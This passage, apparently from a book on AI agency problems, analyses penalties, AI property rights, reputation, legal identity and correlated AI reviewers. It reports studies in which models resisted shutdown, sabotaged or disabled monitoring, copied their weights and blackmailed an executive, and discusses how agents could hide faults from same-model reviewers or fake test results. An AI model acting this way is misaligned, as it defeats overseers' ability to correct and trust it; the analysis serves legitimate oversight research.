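Most of this stake lies in her future. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, works out how much an agent has to value the future before the threat of dismissal will motivate it. Take the queen's minister again. A bonus of 20 is less than the 25 needed to make him work for a single year, since he expects 6 from working (0.8 × 20 − 10) and 8 from coasting (0.4 × 20). But if coasting will cost him his job, he has to compare 6 every year with 8 once. If he values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, he works when

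6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, that is, when δ ≥ 0.25.

A minister who cares even moderately about next year will work for 20. A minister with no next year has a δ of zero, so the queen must pay him the full 25. This result is somewhat too optimistic, because it assumes that coasting always leads to dismissal and hard work never does. A hard-working minister fails a fifth of the time, and the queen can't tell his bad luck from laziness.

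Even the heaviest penalty cannot deter someone who already expects to receive it. A kidnapper who faces execution risks no further punishment by killing his victim. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a misaligned AI would be in this position from the start. Its owners would prefer a system that shares 80% of their goals to one that shares 40%, so they will shut it down or retrain it however it behaves. Threatening to shut it down for bad behaviour would therefore not deter it.

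This argument assumes that the AI expects its owners to discover that it is misaligned. An AI that expects good behaviour to keep it in service for another year has something to lose, and may behave well for that year. But its owners can't rely on the threat once the AI learns that they plan to replace it or thinks it could win a conflict with them.

### An instance with no future

An AI instance that answers one request and then ends has no savings, career or future to lose. By the time anyone discovers what it did, it may no longer exist to be punished. Its principal could punish a later instance of the same model, but whether that would punish the right AI depends on how identity works for copies.

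An instance can still respond to threats if it cares about what happens after its run. People who would risk their lives for their children or a cause can still fear harm to either. Similarly, an instance that wanted a software project to succeed would lose something if its misconduct led the company to cancel the project. To use this threat, the company would have to know what the instance cared about and be able and willing to take it away. It might be unwilling, because the company might want the project to succeed as much as the instance did.

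Threats of future penalties won't deter an AI instance that cares only about its current task, but such an instance also has little reason to plan for the future. It might fake a test result to get a better score, but it would gain nothing from power it would never use. An AI with goals for the distant future has more reason both to fear penalties and to plot against its principals. Making AI systems care about the long term so that penalties deter them could therefore create the danger the penalties were meant to control.

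Financial incentives have a similar problem. Kolt quotes the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots need not care about money and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. A fine or a prison sentence deters such a system only if its objective gives the penalty a negative value. But an agent that doesn't want money is also hard to bribe, and in 2000 the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that people trust computers more than humans partly because computers don't embezzle.

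Engineers could try to make an AI value its own money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that the AI would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Agency law exists largely to manage such conflicts among people, and the engineers would be creating one on purpose. Kolt similarly argues that an AI that valued its freedom might fear confinement but would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

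Developers already use rewards in training, but these work differently from wages. They change the model's weights, and so its future behavior, but don't give it property that a court could later take. A trained model may act as if it wanted a reward, but its principal can't assume that it does.

Su tested whether promises written in a prompt affect two current models, one cheap and one stronger. The sixty tasks included finding a meeting time in several people's calendars and answering questions from documents. Some prompts told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The cheap model got 90% of answers right without this message and 87% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

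Success rose to 100% when Su sent the more valuable tasks to the stronger model and allowed a second attempt after a failure. Su treats extra resources as an incentive if an agent earns them through past performance. But the improvement could have come entirely from the better model and the second attempt, which is more like hiring a stronger worker than motivating the one you have. The experiment also involved no real pay or dismissal, and most of the tasks were too easy to show an improvement. It suggests that an unsupported promise of a bonus doesn't make these models more accurate, but it can't show how an AI would treat property it really owned.

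### Rulers who die and weights that last

Death limits how long a person can hold power, as well as what a principal can threaten them with. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay on totalitarianism that succession is a weak point of such regimes, because the next leader may not want to continue them. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and China began its market reforms two years after Mao's. Caplan worried that technology for extending life could let a dictator postpone succession. A leader's death doesn't guarantee reform, as the Kim family's three generations of rule in North Korea show, but it gives reformers a chance to change the regime without having to defeat that leader first.

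Mortality also gives a ruler's rivals a reason to wait. The heir of an immortal king would have to overthrow him or give up hope of the throne. A ruler who never dies could therefore face more rebellions, and would have a reason to suppress possible rivals more harshly.

An AI's weights don't age, and they can outlast any storage device if they are copied to new ones. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could allow an institution to preserve almost any set of goals for millions of years or more. Error correction would protect the stored goals from damage, and the institution could consult earlier copies of its AI systems to check whether later ones had drifted. It would still need enough power to defeat outside threats. A human dictator could also build a system to pursue his aims after his death, so AI could remove the limit that death places on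 human rulers.

For now, AI systems usually leave their posts much sooner than people do. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies routinely replace old software. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, less than two years after the model's release. A company can impose a term limit on an AI by replacing it, but the limit works only while people can enforce it, whereas a human ruler dies even if nobody can remove him. The company may also keep the old weights and run them again later.

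A term limit on a model doesn't necessarily change who or what is in charge. If each model helps train its successor, a goal could survive several replacements. For succession to work as it does among human leaders, people would need to make sure the new system didn't simply inherit the old one's aims.

### Giving an AI something to lose

A common remedy for judgment-proof people is to make them put up money before they do anything dangerous. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can make people more careful, but can also exclude those who are simply poor. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, but can weaken their incentive to be careful if it can't. An insurer would have as much difficulty as anyone else checking a superhuman AI's work.

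Salib and Goldstein propose a more radical remedy, which is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. They are concerned with systems that have their own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough to resist people but not certain to win. They require the AI to respond to incentives in pursuit of its goals, but not to be conscious.

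They describe the present situation with a simple game. Humans can attack AIs or leave them alone, and AIs have the same choice about humans. An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The payoffs measure how well each side achieves its goals:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
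| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gains by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both would prefer peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the exact numbers matter less than their order.

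A right not to be shut down can make the outcome safer, but Salib and Goldstein find that this depends on how much exploiting an obedient AI produces. Suppose the law makes humans treat obedient AIs better, so that an AI they exploit gets 1,500 instead of nothing and they keep 3,500. The AI now prefers obedience to an attack worth 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which is worth 3,000 to them. If exploitation produces only 3,999 in total, humans can't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000.

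The promise is also hard to believe. Humans give something up each time they improve the AI's treatment, so they have a reason to reverse the improvement later. If they expect AI to become more powerful, they may also prefer to attack while they can still win. An AI that anticipates either move will not trust its rights much.

Both sides can gain from a contract. If a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, both do better by trading at a price of 3, but each is tempted to take what the other provides and give nothing in return. A court that enforces the contract removes the temptation. Humans and AIs couldn't use a contract to promise not to destroy each other, since there might be no court left after a breach. But they could make many smaller deals, in which people might, for example, give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Salib and Goldstein argue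 that the expected value of this trade could eventually outweigh the gain from an attack that would end it.

The amount of trade needed to make peace worthwhile depends on how long both sides expect it to last. Suppose each year of peaceful trade adds 100 to each side's payoff in the original game. An AI that expects more than twenty years of trade would get over 5,000 from peace and have no reason to attack humans who were leaving it alone. An AI that expects its owners to replace it in five years would get at most 3,500 and would still prefer to attack. An AI that thought humans were about to attack would also still do better by striking back than by doing nothing.

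The proposal works less well when the capability gap is very large. Salib and Goldstein exclude AI systems so powerful that they could reliably defeat humanity, since these might need nothing from people. They don't think every superhuman AI would be in this class, because people can have a comparative advantage even when an AI is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Unlike the surgeon, an AI can be copied whenever a company has spare computing power, so human work keeps its value only if computing power stays scarce enough. Even then, an AI could gain more by taking what people own than by trading with them.

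An AI that owns property is easier to fine, but it is also more powerful. Hanson pointed out that AIs able to save and invest might end up with most of the world's capital. At 5% a year above inflation, $100,000 grows to about $13 million in a century, and an AI wouldn't need to divide it among heirs. It could use some of the money to hire people, buy computing power or lobby. A cap on its wealth would reduce this danger, but would make the AI judgment-proof again for large harms.

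### Accepting shutdown

A surgeon who loses her job can look for another, and if she refuses to leave, the police can remove her. An AI that valued its contracts and its future might lose both at shutdown. Su argues that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent must also make termination a loss to it, and that a sufficiently capable agent could learn to protect its position. Su infers this from the repeated relationship in the minister example and does not test it. The conclusion follows directly for an agent that values its own continuation, but it need not apply to one that wants to keep working only as long as its principal wants it to. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI that preference reliably.

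Salib and Goldstein cite experiments from 2024 in which AI systems expected people to replace them with systems that had different goals. Some responded by introducing subtle mistakes, trying to disable the mechanisms that monitored them, or copying what they took to be their own weights to another server. These actions served an objective that the researchers had given the systems. The experiments therefore show that an AI with a task can treat replacement as an obstacle to it, even if nobody has given it property or a salary, but they don't show a general wish to survive.

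In a 2025 study published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to prevent the replacement, so this rate is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work. Anthropic has since reported much lower rates for newer Claude models, sometimes zero. Training may have made these models accept replacement, but they could also be behaving well because they recognise a well-known test.

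Su's proposed system tries to limit the danger by giving a new agent little authority and expanding it gradually. The principal can also erase the agent's accumulated memory and status without negotiating. This power protects her, but it weakens the incentive, because an agent has less reason to work for a future she can cancel at any time. In Su's simulation, removing the reward for long service changed the return on resources by only 0.1%, because immediate bonuses were enough to motivate the agents. The simulation gives little reason to accept the extra risk of making an AI value its continued operation.

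An employer can make dismissal easier by offering severance pay, and a principal could similarly promise to store an AI's weights for possible later use or to spend money on a cause it values. Suppose continued operation is worth 100 to the AI and resisting shutdown has a 10% chance of success. If the AI would lose the severance by trying and failing, it should accept any offer worth more than 10. If its chance of success rises to 90%, the offer must be worth more than 90. An offer above 100 would give it a reason to provoke its own shutdown. As the AI becomes better at resisting, the range of safe offers narrows, and the principal has to find it without knowing exactly what the AI values.

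## Reputation and an identity that lasts

Severance pay works only if the principal knows what an AI values. Reputation requires less of her. A family doctor who hears that a surgeon's patients keep returning with infections sends the next patient to someone else. The surgeon knows this, so she has a reason to take care even when nobody is checking her. The doctors only need to know who operated and have another surgeon to choose. Nobody has to establish fault in court or collect a fine.

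A surgeon can't easily change identity to avoid being linked to last year's operations, whereas an AI agent can get a new name in seconds. It is also often unclear what the agent's old name referred to.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose a good name earns an agent 1 per period, and the agent values each period at 0.95 of the one before. Its income from the next period onward is then worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19.

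If cheating a client brings in 10 and ruins the name for good, the agent would be giving up 19 to get 10, so honesty pays. The answer can change if the agent can buy a new name for 3:

| What happens after cheating | Gain from cheating | Cost of a new name | Value of later income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never works again | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Clients trust the new name at once | 10 | 3 | 19 | 26 |
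| The new name earns nothing for 15 periods | 10 | 3 | 8.8 | 15.8 |

An honest agent gets 19. A cheating agent gets much more than that when clients trust strangers, but less when newcomers have to wait 15 periods. A wait of nine periods would be just long enough to deter cheating. No waiting period deters an agent that can take more than 19 at once, because a good reputation is worth at most 19.

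Honest newcomers have to wait too, since clients can't tell them from cheats with new names. Their future income is worth 8.8 instead of 19. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that this loss is very hard to avoid. They model a large population of players who meet at random, have limited lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, and no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation.

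*The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion by studying which strategies survive when players can escape a bad reputation by changing their names. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, is stable only if new names are expensive. Players who judge others by their records can defeat those who change names, but only if they rarely cooperate with strangers, which leaves everyone worse off.

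An earlier version of Friedman and Resnick's paper, *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1998), discusses two ways to spare newcomers from distrust. One is an entry fee. In the example, a fee slightly above 10 would make cheating unprofitable even if clients trusted every newcomer. But an honest agent that expected to earn only 0.5 per period would have future earnings worth 9.5, so it would stay out. The other is a free pseudonym that its holder can't replace. Friedman and Resnick show how to issue one with standard encryption while keeping the holder anonymous. To do this for AI agents, though, the issuer would have to know which of them count as the same agent.

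An AI's owner could also build up spare identities in advance. A surgeon can't practise under fifty names at once, but a company could run fifty agents, let each build up a good record, and have one cheat whenever the gain was worth losing that agent's reputation. The other forty-nine would keep their clients as long as nobody connected them with the one that cheated.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

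In the example, cheating always brings in 10, but clients usually entrust more money to an agent with a better reputation. A good reputation then gives the agent more to lose and also more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models which effect is stronger.

They measure reputation in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The level is how well clients rate the agent on average, and the maturity is how much evidence supports that rating. In their numerical work, the volume of business an agent attracts is the square root of the level times the maturity, so an excellent rating from a handful of clients attracts little business. In each period the agent can work honestly, choosing how much to spend on quality, or it can take part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

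Their baseline figures give an honest agent 6% of its volume in fees and a cheat 70%. Restarting costs 0.05, and a new identity begins with a volume of only 0.01. The sums are simplest if reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed. Suppose the agent values each period at 0.9 of the one before. With a volume of *v*, honest work is worth 0.06*v*/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6*v*. Cheating brings in 0.7*v*, less 0.05 for restarting, plus about 0.005 for the new identity's future. Cheating therefore pays if

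0.7*v* − 0.045 > 0.6*v*, that is, if *v* is above about 0.45.

An agent with a rating of 0.9 would stay honest when its record's maturity was 0.2 but cheat by the time the maturity reached 0.25. It cheats even though it loses nearly all its future business, since the new identity never recovers in this simple case. Clients who hand over more money because an agent has a long, excellent record could be leading it past the point where cheating pays.

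The result depends heavily on how much the agent values the future. If it values each period at 0.95 of the one before, honest work is worth 1.2*v* and the agent never gains by cheating. Gatta and colleagues link this discount factor to how often clients arrive, since an agent with frequent clients waits less for its next fee.

Requiring a stake can restore honesty. The agent deposits an amount proportional to the money it handles and forfeits the deposit if it cheats. With a 10% stake, the cheat keeps 0.6*v*. Honest work also becomes slightly less profitable, because the agent could have earned something on the locked money. If that is 3% per period, honest work is worth 0.57*v*, and cheating pays only at volumes above about 1.5. Volume in the model never exceeds 1, so the agent always stays honest. An agent that cared only about the current period would need a stake of about 61%, which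 is a problem if the agent is an instance that ends when its task does.

Stakes also lower the quality of work, because an honest agent that has to lock up more money gains less from future business and so spends less on doing the work well. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a market should set the stake only as high as needed to prevent cheating. They also find that a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for a very busy agent if the locked money would have earned a lot elsewhere. Under their assumptions, this never makes an honest agent cheat, though they suspect that very large stakes could.

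They then solved the full model on a computer, for a grid of 300 levels by 300 maturities, and measured the share of combinations at which cheating is the agent's best choice. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced this share. Forcing a cheat to start under a new name also reduced it, compared with letting the cheat keep its old name and long record with a lower rating. A new name in this model attracts almost no business, so this result follows from the same logic as Friedman and Resnick's concern about easily replaced names, even though it may look like the opposite. The simple threshold was accurate when reputations changed slowly. When each period counted for 10% or 20% of the agent's reputation, the threshold became less accurate, and a better reputation no longer always made cheating more tempting.

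The model uses no data from real markets, and it assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation. A very capable agent might cheat without its clients noticing. In the persuasion experiments, listeners felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones, so an agent could get excellent ratings for bad advice. A stake has the same weakness, because the agent loses its deposit only if someone establishes that it cheated.

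### A public register of agents

Software developers have begun to build markets that resemble this model. In August 2025 they proposed ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Gatta and colleagues describe its three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token with a permanent identifier, a description of what the agent can do and the blockchain address that controls it. The reputation registry lets clients post public feedback about an agent, and each marketplace can combine this feedback into a score in its own way. The validation registry holds further evidence, such as a cryptographic proof or a hardware check on how the agent runs.

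Other systems handle payments. x402, which launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computing power over the web. ERC-8183, a proposal from February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator decides whether the agent has done the job.

These registries make an agent's past public, but they don't necessarily show who is behind it. Anyone can create a new identity at little cost, and the standard doesn't require identities to be linked to a verified person or company. An owner could also replace the model behind a well-rated token with a cheaper one and keep the ratings, unless clients insisted on evidence of which model was running. A client may therefore learn little from even many good reviews about the system that will do the work.

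### How many AIs did it

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these AIs has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody admits to running the copy named in the logs, and the cheap agents no longer exist.

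It is hard to say how many AIs took part. The copies started out identical, but each had its own task and memory. Models from different companies may have worked together so closely that they behaved like one agent. In a longer job, the owner could replace the weights, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original remained. Inspecting the models wouldn't settle the question, because researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

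Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that might matter in law. The first, thin identity, links an AI's action to the human or company answerable for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Even this is difficult, because people who might be sued would prefer their agents to be hard to trace, and starting a new AI instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

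An AI has a thick identity if it is a single, lasting actor with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches the AI that acted. To show why thin identity isn't enough, Arbel and colleagues imagine that a shop worker goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only the shop. Punishing the shop may help if a manager could have prevented the killings, but often only the worker could have. They expect that harm by AI agents will often be preventable only by the agents themselves, because owners can't follow every decision without losing the benefit of delegating.

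They explain where the boundary should go with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second, so drawing the boundary requires knowing what they want.

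Copies of a model could be like either pair of twins, and the little evidence available is hard to interpret. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It did so less often when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they read that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The models may only have been sensitive to wording, but that would also be a problem for thick identity, since an identity whose boundary changes with the prompt is a poor target for a penalty.

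The question already affects what companies do. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. If such a model were trying to protect a single conversation, or a group of instances working together, storing the weights would not preserve it.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", that AIs would run and identified humans would own. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and file lawsuits, which are rights that Salib and Goldstein wanted to give AI systems directly. Others could also sue the A-corp. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do, although courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud.

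An A-corp would act through digital keys. Its human owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AIs. One instance might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against a public registry before accepting an order, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. Anything done with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not blame a subordinate for exceeding instructions.

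This would give every agent inside the system thin identity, since investigators could trace the keys from an action back to a human owner whom a victim could sue. Each agent would also have a lasting name to which clients could attach a reputation. Voluntary registration would miss many of the cases that matter most, because a pedestrian doesn't choose which AI-driven car hits her and a money launderer prefers not to know who his partners are. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to register before they take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check their credentials.

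Even then, identities could become disposable again, because an owner might set up a new A-corp for every risky job. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this. As in the earlier example, that cost would have to exceed the gain from cheating. A registration fee of a few hundred dollars might stop petty fraud, but it wouldn't stop a million-dollar theft.

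One of the broader objections they answer is that they treat software as if it had human feelings. Like Salib and Goldstein, they reply that an AI only has to respond to incentives in pursuit of its goals. But an instance that cares only about its current task wouldn't fear a later fine.

Another objection is that an A-corp might behave well for years, grow rich and then turn on people. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could see and seize its money, that a prosperous A-corp would have less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would defend the legal order they profited from. The first point assumes the courts are stronger than the A-corp. The second is Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade. Gatta and colleagues' model shows that this argument can fail just when an agent's reputation is best, because clients then entrust the agent with the most money.

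They also consider Hanson's worry that AIs could end up owning most of the economy. They answer that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and restrict their activities. Taxing and restricting them depends on people keeping real authority as well as the formal right to vote and legislate.

### Would an A-corp have coherent goals?

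The A-corp is a lasting entity that the law can punish, but thick identity also requires it to have a stable set of goals. Arbel and colleagues expect these to emerge without anyone designing them. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. An AI with the master key would therefore be careful about sharing it. An AI trying to book a flight to Istanbul would not give full control to one trying to book a flight to Copenhagen, but it might let that AI compare taxi prices. Managers that chose their partners badly would waste the A-corp's money and bankrupt it. The A-corps that survived would be those that had organised themselves around consistent goals.

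Nobody has tested whether a changing group of language models would settle on one set of goals. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal payoffs change, but this only supports the claim that models can respond to incentives.

The manager has to judge what other AIs want, which is the same problem that makes AI hard for people to oversee. An AI might find this easier, especially with exact copies of itself. But Arbel and colleagues concede that AIs may not know their own goals any better than we do. If so, the argument relies mostly on bankruptcy. Bankruptcy removes companies that lose money, but a company can make money without being coherent. Many human firms survive for decades while their departments fight each other. An A-corp that hid its harm well would also survive. If developers keep replacing models every year or two,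 the arrangements that made one A-corp successful may not work with the next model.

An A-corp's money also ultimately belongs to its human owner. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. The AI would then have little reason to protect those assets. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AIs by letting them spend some of the assets on the AIs' own goals. Without such pay, the threat of a fine mainly deters AIs that already want the A-corp to prosper, and those are the AIs whose goals are closest to their owners'.

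The most serious difficulty is that copies of one popular model might run many A-corps. Suppose they run a hundred and all care about the same cause. One commits a fraud and spends the 10 it gains on the cause, and a court then takes its remaining assets, worth 5. The cause is still 5 better off, and the other ninety-nine A-corps are untouched. The A-corps are legally separate, but in practice they behave like the twins who don't mind which of them the law punishes. Arbel and colleagues say their system can govern AIs that care about their copies, provided the copies are all in the same A-corp, but copies of a widely used model would be spread across many.

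If the prediction came true, the A-corp would be easier to deter, but its goals would not necessarily be good. A misaligned AI that coordinated its subordinates well and guarded its money carefully would have thick identity and would be more dangerous than a disorganised one.

### Reputation for the developer and the model

The best reply to all this is that an instance doesn't need its own reputation. People judge a bank rather than each of its cash machines, and they could similarly judge an AI by its developer or by the model version it runs on. A developer has a brand, customers and investors, and it can't discard them as easily as an agent can discard a name.

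In one respect, this kind of reputation works better for AI than for people. If an instance makes a certain mistake, other instances of the same version are likely to make it too, so each client's experience helps all the others. The hospital board needed about 500 operations to have a good chance of catching a dangerous surgeon, which might take years. A popular model could do 500 similar tasks in minutes. If its results were visibly bad, clients would find out quickly, and the developer would lose far more business than one surgeon could.

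That gives developers a strong reason to remove faults that are common, visible and easy to trace to the model. A company whose assistant often deleted customers' files would soon have to fix the assistant or lose those customers. Such faults probably include most everyday failures that users care about.

Reputation works less well as a constraint when fault is hard to trace. The developer can blame the business that wrote the instructions, and the business can blame the model. A business that misuses a model may also keep all the gain while the developer suffers most of the reputational damage. The developer then has to police its customers, which it can't do with open models, because anyone can download the weights, alter them and run them under another name.

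A model version's record is good evidence of how that version behaves, but the developer may soon replace that version. The developer's name lasts longer but is weaker evidence, because the next model may behave differently even though the same company trained it. Clients who trust a new version because they liked the old one are giving a newcomer full trust with no waiting period. They could test each version on small jobs first, but they would lose months of use of a better model, just as the honest newcomers Friedman and Resnick describe lose income.

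Small jobs also can't reveal whether a model will misbehave when the stakes are high. A version that would misbehave only when it controlled a large sum of money or a critical system could complete millions of ordinary tasks without a complaint. Clients would then give it larger jobs, and many instances could start misbehaving at about the same time. The developer would lose its reputation afterwards, but a single failure of that size could do more harm than the company's entire value.

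A misaligned model may not care whether its developer loses customers. The risk to the developer's reputation affects the model only through what the company does in response, such as testing the model more carefully, retraining it or delaying its release. These measures help only if the company can find the fault, and even a company eager to protect its reputation may be unable to find it in a model more capable than its own staff.

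## Second opinions, rivals and informers when the agents are copies

A company that can't find a fault in its own model can ask somebody else to look for it. People often control experts this way. A patient who doubts her surgeon can show the scan to a second surgeon, who trained elsewhere and probably makes different mistakes. The second surgeon would like to have her as a patient, so he has little reason to cover for the first. If the two agreed to split the profits from needless operations, they would also need nurses, secretaries and a pathologist to keep quiet, and any of them could go to the police.

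An AI agent's reviewers, competitors and accomplices may all run on the same weights as the agent, or on weights another company trained in a similar way. They could then miss the same faults, refuse to undercut one another and keep one another's secrets. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, and an incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on whether models report each other.

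### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. Now suppose that in a share *c* of cases the reviewers think so alike that either all of them catch the fault or all of them miss it, and that they are independent the rest of the time. If *q* is the chance that a single reviewer misses the fault, the chance that all three do is

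*c*·*q* + (1 − *c*)·*q*³.

With *c* at 0.6, this comes to about 12%. Two reviewers would miss 13.6% and a hundred would still miss 12%, because extra reviewers don't help when they all think alike. This is called correlated failure: several checkers miss the same fault for the same reason. A principal could make a miss as unlikely as she wanted by hiring more reviewers if they were independent, but when they are correlated she can't get below *c*·*q*.

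In this simple model, *c* equals the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which researchers can measure. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. It isn't 0 for human reviewers either, since doctors, for example, read the same textbooks.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Being from the same company raised the match rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points, and more accurate models matched more often. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong,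 so it is not the *c* of the formula. Two models might choose the same wrong answer every time they both fail, yet rarely fail on the same question.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. An applicant whom one model underrates therefore can't count on another model to rank them more fairly.

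Models seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate bands, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a model from another developer 67%, although the second was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

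Both studies used models that are now old, but the newer results are no better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

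Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. These three were right about 92% of the time on one set of questions, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Both papers convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. A panel of *k* judges is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) independent ones. The last column below applies the earlier formula to three reviewers who each miss 20% of faults:

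| Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Faults that three such reviewers would all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.18 | 3.8 | 4.3% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 11.6% |

The formula overestimates how often every member of a large panel will be wrong together. With Kohli's correlation and average error rate, it predicts that all nine models would be wrong on about 127 items, but they were all wrong on only 51. Real models' errors overlap in smaller groups, so a ninth reviewer sometimes catches what the other eight missed.

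Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same questions, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The estimate is rough because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing from the pooled answers and scored people against the majority answer of those same people. Some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

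Even a different kind of automated judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a separate type of product for grading work. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading or conventions that nobody had explained to either kind of judge, but the experiments can't distinguish between these.

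None of these tests asked a model to find a fault that another model had hidden on purpose. An agent running on the same weights as its reviewer could judge from its own reactions what the reviewer would overlook, and hide the fault there. The real overlap could therefore be worse than the measured one.

A reviewer that knows less than the agent can also reject good work. In Kim and colleagues' tests, AI judges marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A principal who relied on such a judge to oversee a superhuman agent might reject some of the agent's best answers because the judge didn't know enough to recognise them.

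### Rivals that cost almost nothing

Copying also gives principals a nearly unlimited supply of rival agents. In Hanson's summary of the economics, agency problems get harder when an agent is hard to replace and when agents can coordinate. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, but a company can start another AI instance in seconds. Unless the instances coordinate, such easy replacement should lower agency rents considerably.

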